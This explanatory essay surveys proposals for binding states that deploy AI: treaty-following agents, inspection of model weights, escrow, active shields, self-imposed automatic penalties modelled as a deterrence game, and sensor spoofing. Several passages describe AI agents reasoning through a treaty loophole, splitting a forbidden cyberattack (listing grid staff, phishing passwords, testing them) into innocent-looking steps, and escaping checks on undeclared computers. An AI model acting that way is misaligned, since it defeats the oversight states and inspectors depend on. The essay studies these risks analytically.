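In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its control. The commission wrote in its commentary that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars conclude that the acts of an AI agent can't count as acts of state.

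Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the requirement of "some" human action is easy to meet, because people deploy the agents and give them instructions. The state also supplies the computing power the agents need to run. They recommend treating an agent's acts as the state's own, without making the agent a legal person. That is sensible, because if the agent were a separate legal person, the government could blame it instead.

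An agent might also exploit its lack of legal status. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law places duties on persons. AI systems are not currently legal persons, so telling one to follow the law has little clear meaning. An agent could reason that a treaty binds only states, so it is free to do what the treaty forbids. The parties could close this loophole by naming the agents the treaty covers and accepting responsibility for what those agents do.

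Investigators would still have to trace a breach to its source. *How to Count AIs* explains that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, so it may be hard to establish which one acted. A team of agents may also divide a forbidden job into steps that each look lawful. One agent could list a grid operator's employees, another could write them a message asking for a password, and a third could test the passwords that came back. Each might conclude that another agent committed any breach. If the state is responsible for all its agents, it matters less which one was at fault, but the victim still has to show which state the attack came from.

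### Checking another state's agents

Treaty-following agents would make inspection less intrusive in one respect. Inspectors wouldn't need to see a government's orders to its agents, because the agents would refuse any that broke the treaty. Inspectors would still need to know that the agents do refuse such orders, that nobody has altered them since the last check, and that the government has no other agents.

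The government that runs an agent normally has its weights, so it could undo the training that makes the agent refuse requests. Patell and Guest describe this as cheap. A rival would therefore want proof that the weights in use still match an approved version. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that inspectors monitor data centres' energy use, and that every agent connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare the agent's legal judgements with another model's. Chip locks could enforce some of these checks.

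None of these checks would catch an agent running on undeclared computers. Maas and Olasunkanmi think governments would struggle to hide large data centres, since rivals can look for signs such as power use. But running a few copies of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The checks would probably work better against routine breaches by thousands of agents than against a small secret team of agents, which might be enough for one serious cyberattack.

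### Three ways to bind a state that is far ahead

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines a more extreme situation, in which the United States gains such a lead in AI that it could impose its will on other countries without fearing retaliation (a "decisive strategic advantage"). It is unclear whether this is possible, but a rival that expected it might start a war to prevent it. A promise of good behaviour would do little to reassure the rival, because a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest therefore consider three mechanisms that they call speculative.

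With an escrow, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets came back on a fixed date, it could attack once it had them back. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in another country, where American users could use them over a network but the host could seize or destroy them.

The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because powerful AI might make the depositor much richer. A deposit worth 5 percent of a country's yearly output would be worth only 0.5 percent of that output if the economy grew tenfold. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as an alternative, since AI can't make more of them. A country strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take its deposit back by force, unless the third party destroyed it first.

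Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1987) described active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. In the strongest form, the weapon could fire only after an enemy had attacked. A rival would have to verify this restriction and check that the shield's owner did not also have too many ordinary weapons.

A simpler version would check only the weapon's location. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Entry into airspace is much easier to define than an attack, but the missile also couldn't be used to retaliate against that rival. This limit would suit weapons meant to defend a country's own territory better than it would suit a nuclear deterrent.

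Automatic degradation is a penalty that a state sets up against itself. If sensors detect that the state has struck first, a mechanism locks or destroys some of its key assets, such as weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's toy example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They cite the return of UN sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent. A government had to start that process, but with automatic degradation a machine would decide that an attack had taken place. Unlike the coded locks on nuclear weapons, this penalty is meant to restrain the head of government too.

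### How large the penalty must be

To work out when a penalty would reassure a rival, Patell and Guest adapt a game that the political scientist James Fearon used to study threats. State A may be restrained or aggressive, and State B can't tell which. State A first accepts a penalty, *m*, that applies only if it later attacks. This is called tying hands. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If B doesn't, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A would gain *V* from doing so, and a restrained A would gain nothing.

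The penalty *m* deters an attack if it is at least *V*. If *V* is 100, a penalty of 100 means that even an aggressive state gains nothing by attacking. B can then safely choose not to attack without knowing A's intentions.

It is harder to design a penalty that reveals those intentions. Both kinds of state want to avoid a war, so both will normally accept the penalty. An aggressive state gives itself away only if it would rather refuse and fight B at once, which requires two conditions:

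- Accepting the penalty and then attacking must be no better than war, so *V* − *m* ≤ −*c*, or *m* ≥ *V* + *c*.
- Accepting it and then holding back must also be no better than war. An aggressive state may fear that B will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If *r* is the cost it expects from this, *r* must be at least *c*.

With *V* = 100 and *c* = 40, the penalty must be at least 140 and the fear at least 40. The table shows an aggressive state's choices for penalties above and below these limits. Refusing the penalty leads to war and a payoff of −40 in every row.

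| Penalty *m* | Fear *r* | Accept, then attack (*V* − *m*) | Accept, then hold back (−*r*) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Accept, then attack |
| 110 | 0 | −10 | 0 | Accept, then hold back |
| 150 | 0 | −50 | 0 | Accept, then hold back |
| 110 | 50 | −10 | −50 | Accept, then attack |
| 150 | 50 | −50 | −50 | Refuse and fight |

If an aggressive state gains *V* = 100 from attacking, a penalty of 110 deters it when it has no fear of waiting. The same penalty fails if the state expects to lose *r* = 50 by waiting, because it would lose only 10 by attacking. Deterring a fearful state therefore takes a penalty of at least *V* + *r*, or 150 in this example.

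Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't work in this game. An aggressive state would pay to avoid a war and then attack anyway, because the money is gone whatever it does. The cost has to depend on whether the state attacks.

The game also assumes that the penalty always follows an attack. If the trigger detected only 80 percent of attacks, the penalty would have to be 125 to deter as well as a guaranteed penalty of 100. The biggest uncertainty is *V*, because nobody knows how much leaders would value world domination. It may be more than any penalty they would accept.

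### The cost of a false trigger

A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state would be a disaster for a peaceful one if it were triggered by mistake. If the chance of a false trigger is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 26 percent over 30 years.

In the numerical example, a 10 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of about 10, while a war means a loss of 40. State A would gain from the mechanism only if it lowered the chance of war over those ten years by about 24 percentage points. With a penalty of 140, the reduction would have to be about 33 points. These figures leave out the danger that a false trigger would cut the power to A's military data centres during a real crisis, when an enemy could exploit the outage.

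A 1 percent error rate may be optimistic, because the mechanism would have to recognise a first strike. Patell and Guest define this as a pre-emptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, so whether an attack qualifies depends partly on the attacker's purpose. Sensors can flag unusual military activity within seconds, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that leaders still have to work out what the other side intends. Governments also dispute what counts as defence. The United States justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran partly as defence of another country, and Patell and Guest expect that a government could excuse an AI-enabled attack in the same way.

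### Faking an attack and hiding one

States would also try to deceive the sensors. The two mechanisms respond to opposite events, so the owner and its rival would want to deceive them in opposite ways.

| Mechanism | How the owner could cheat | How a rival could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons | Hide its own attack so that the weapons stay locked |
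| Automatic degradation | Hide its own attack to escape the penalty | Fake an attack by the owner to set off the penalty |

Patell and Guest think that hiding an attack will often be easier than faking one, because hiding it may only require jamming a signal, while faking it may require forging a message protected by cryptography. For sensors that measure physical events, faking may be easier. A large conventional explosion might fool a seismic sensor, but hiding a missile launch from every radar would be very hard.

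Designers have to decide whether a lost signal should count as an attack. If it does not, jamming an active shield would keep its owner's weapons locked during an attack, and jamming would also let an aggressor escape automatic degradation. If it does, an ordinary power cut could unlock the weapons or trigger the penalty.

Requiring two sensors to agree makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide. Suppose an opponent has a 10 percent chance of making any one sensor report a false attack and a 10 percent chance of blinding it. If the two sensors are independent, the chance of faking an attack falls to 1 percent, but the chance of hiding a real one rises to 19 percent, because the opponent needs to blind only one sensor.

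Negotiating the trigger would be difficult because each government would have an incentive to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake or hide. A limit on where a weapon may go would be easier to agree on than a definition of attack, because it would leave less room for such tricks.

### Should anyone be able to stop the penalty?

The risk of a false trigger is a strong argument for an emergency stop. The Security Council could have voted to stop sanctions on Iran from returning, and a penalty on a country's own defences could do much more damage than those sanctions. But a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to force whoever controlled the stop to use it. Patell and Guest leave open whether an emergency stop would be desirable.

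Schelling's argument about automatic nuclear retaliation counts against letting anyone stop an automatic penalty. In a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, he imagines a "little black box" that responds to an attack without a human decision. The more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test the owner's nerve, because there is nobody to frighten or persuade. The same would apply to a penalty that a state sets against itself. If its leaders thought they could talk somebody into stopping the penalty, they might risk a first strike.

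Someone other than the restricted state would need to hold the power to stop the penalty. A rival might willingly let a wrongly triggered penalty continue. A neutral country would have less reason to abuse the power, but it would have to decide within minutes whether a great power had started a war.

A reversible penalty would reduce the harm from a false trigger. Patell and Guest suggest that the mechanism could lock assets for a set period instead of destroying them. For example, it might cut power to the data centres for three days and extend the outage only if inspectors confirmed an attack. However, an aggressive state might accept a three-day outage if it expected to win within that time, or if it had other data centres that the mechanism did not cover.

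### Successor systems

A state could also escape the restrictions by leaving them in place on its existing AI systems and training a new one without them. Treaty-following agents have the same problem, since a new generation of models replaces the old one every few months.

Patell and Guest describe two possible answers. The mechanism could treat building unrestricted systems as a violation and start degrading existing assets as soon as it detected this. Alternatively, AI systems that help develop other AI systems could refuse to work on a successor unless it carried the same restriction. If this worked every time, each generation would pass the restriction on to the next.

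Each generation of agents would have to pass on the restriction very reliably. If each had a 95 percent chance of passing it on intact, the restriction would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. The agents would also need broad authority and network access to police their successors. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that this could be dangerous if the agents were faulty or hostile.

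A restriction that survives every attempt to remove it would also be dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could use the same technique to lock in a bad rule. Even a perfect chain of restricted systems might not be enough, because an AI system that refused to design weapons could still make a discovery in physics or biology that human engineers used to build a weapon.

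### Would any state accept such terms?

Patell and Guest themselves think it "very unlikely" that the United States would today give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way, and "far from obvious" that it should. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, a credible promise might still be feasible, but only with great political effort and technical breakthroughs.

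They reject the objection that such restraint would be a favour to America's enemies. Its purpose is to spare the United States a war, and during the Cold War the country sometimes, for the sake of stability, gave up the ability to fight a nuclear war more effectively. That is a good reason to consider restraint, though accepting a mechanism that could cripple the country by mistake is a much bigger sacrifice than changing the mix of missiles.

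A recent dispute suggests that armed forces will resist even the milder step of using agents that refuse orders. Anthropic trained its model Claude to refuse requests for autonomous targeting, and the Pentagon blacklisted the model. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* points out that the company was making a judgement about the use of force that states have traditionally made by treaty. A treaty-following agent would avoid that objection, because governments would write the rule. Commanders might still dislike a system that could refuse an order in battle, especially if they suspected the enemy's agents would not refuse.

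In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a strategy with the practical advantage that the leading country doesn't have to agree to it. They expect that a country would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it saw the rival turning its lead in AI into a lasting advantage. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, but don't consider whether a state could deliberately earn that trust. Sabotage may also provoke the war that Patell and Guest want to prevent.

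Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the case they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure what the United States could or would do. Suppose a rival sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would reach it if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then attack. The combined chance of an attack is about 22 percent. If the rival would lose 40 from a preventive war and 200 from defeat by the United States, a preventive war is worthwhile when the combined chance is above 20 percent.

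Lowering only the last estimate from 60 to 50 percent would reduce the combined chance to 18 percent, and the rival would do better to wait. Patell and Guest think that several more ordinary measures together might achieve that, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, appointing officials with a record of restraint, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. But a new president could repeal or ignore most of these measures, and the rival would have to allow for that in its estimate.
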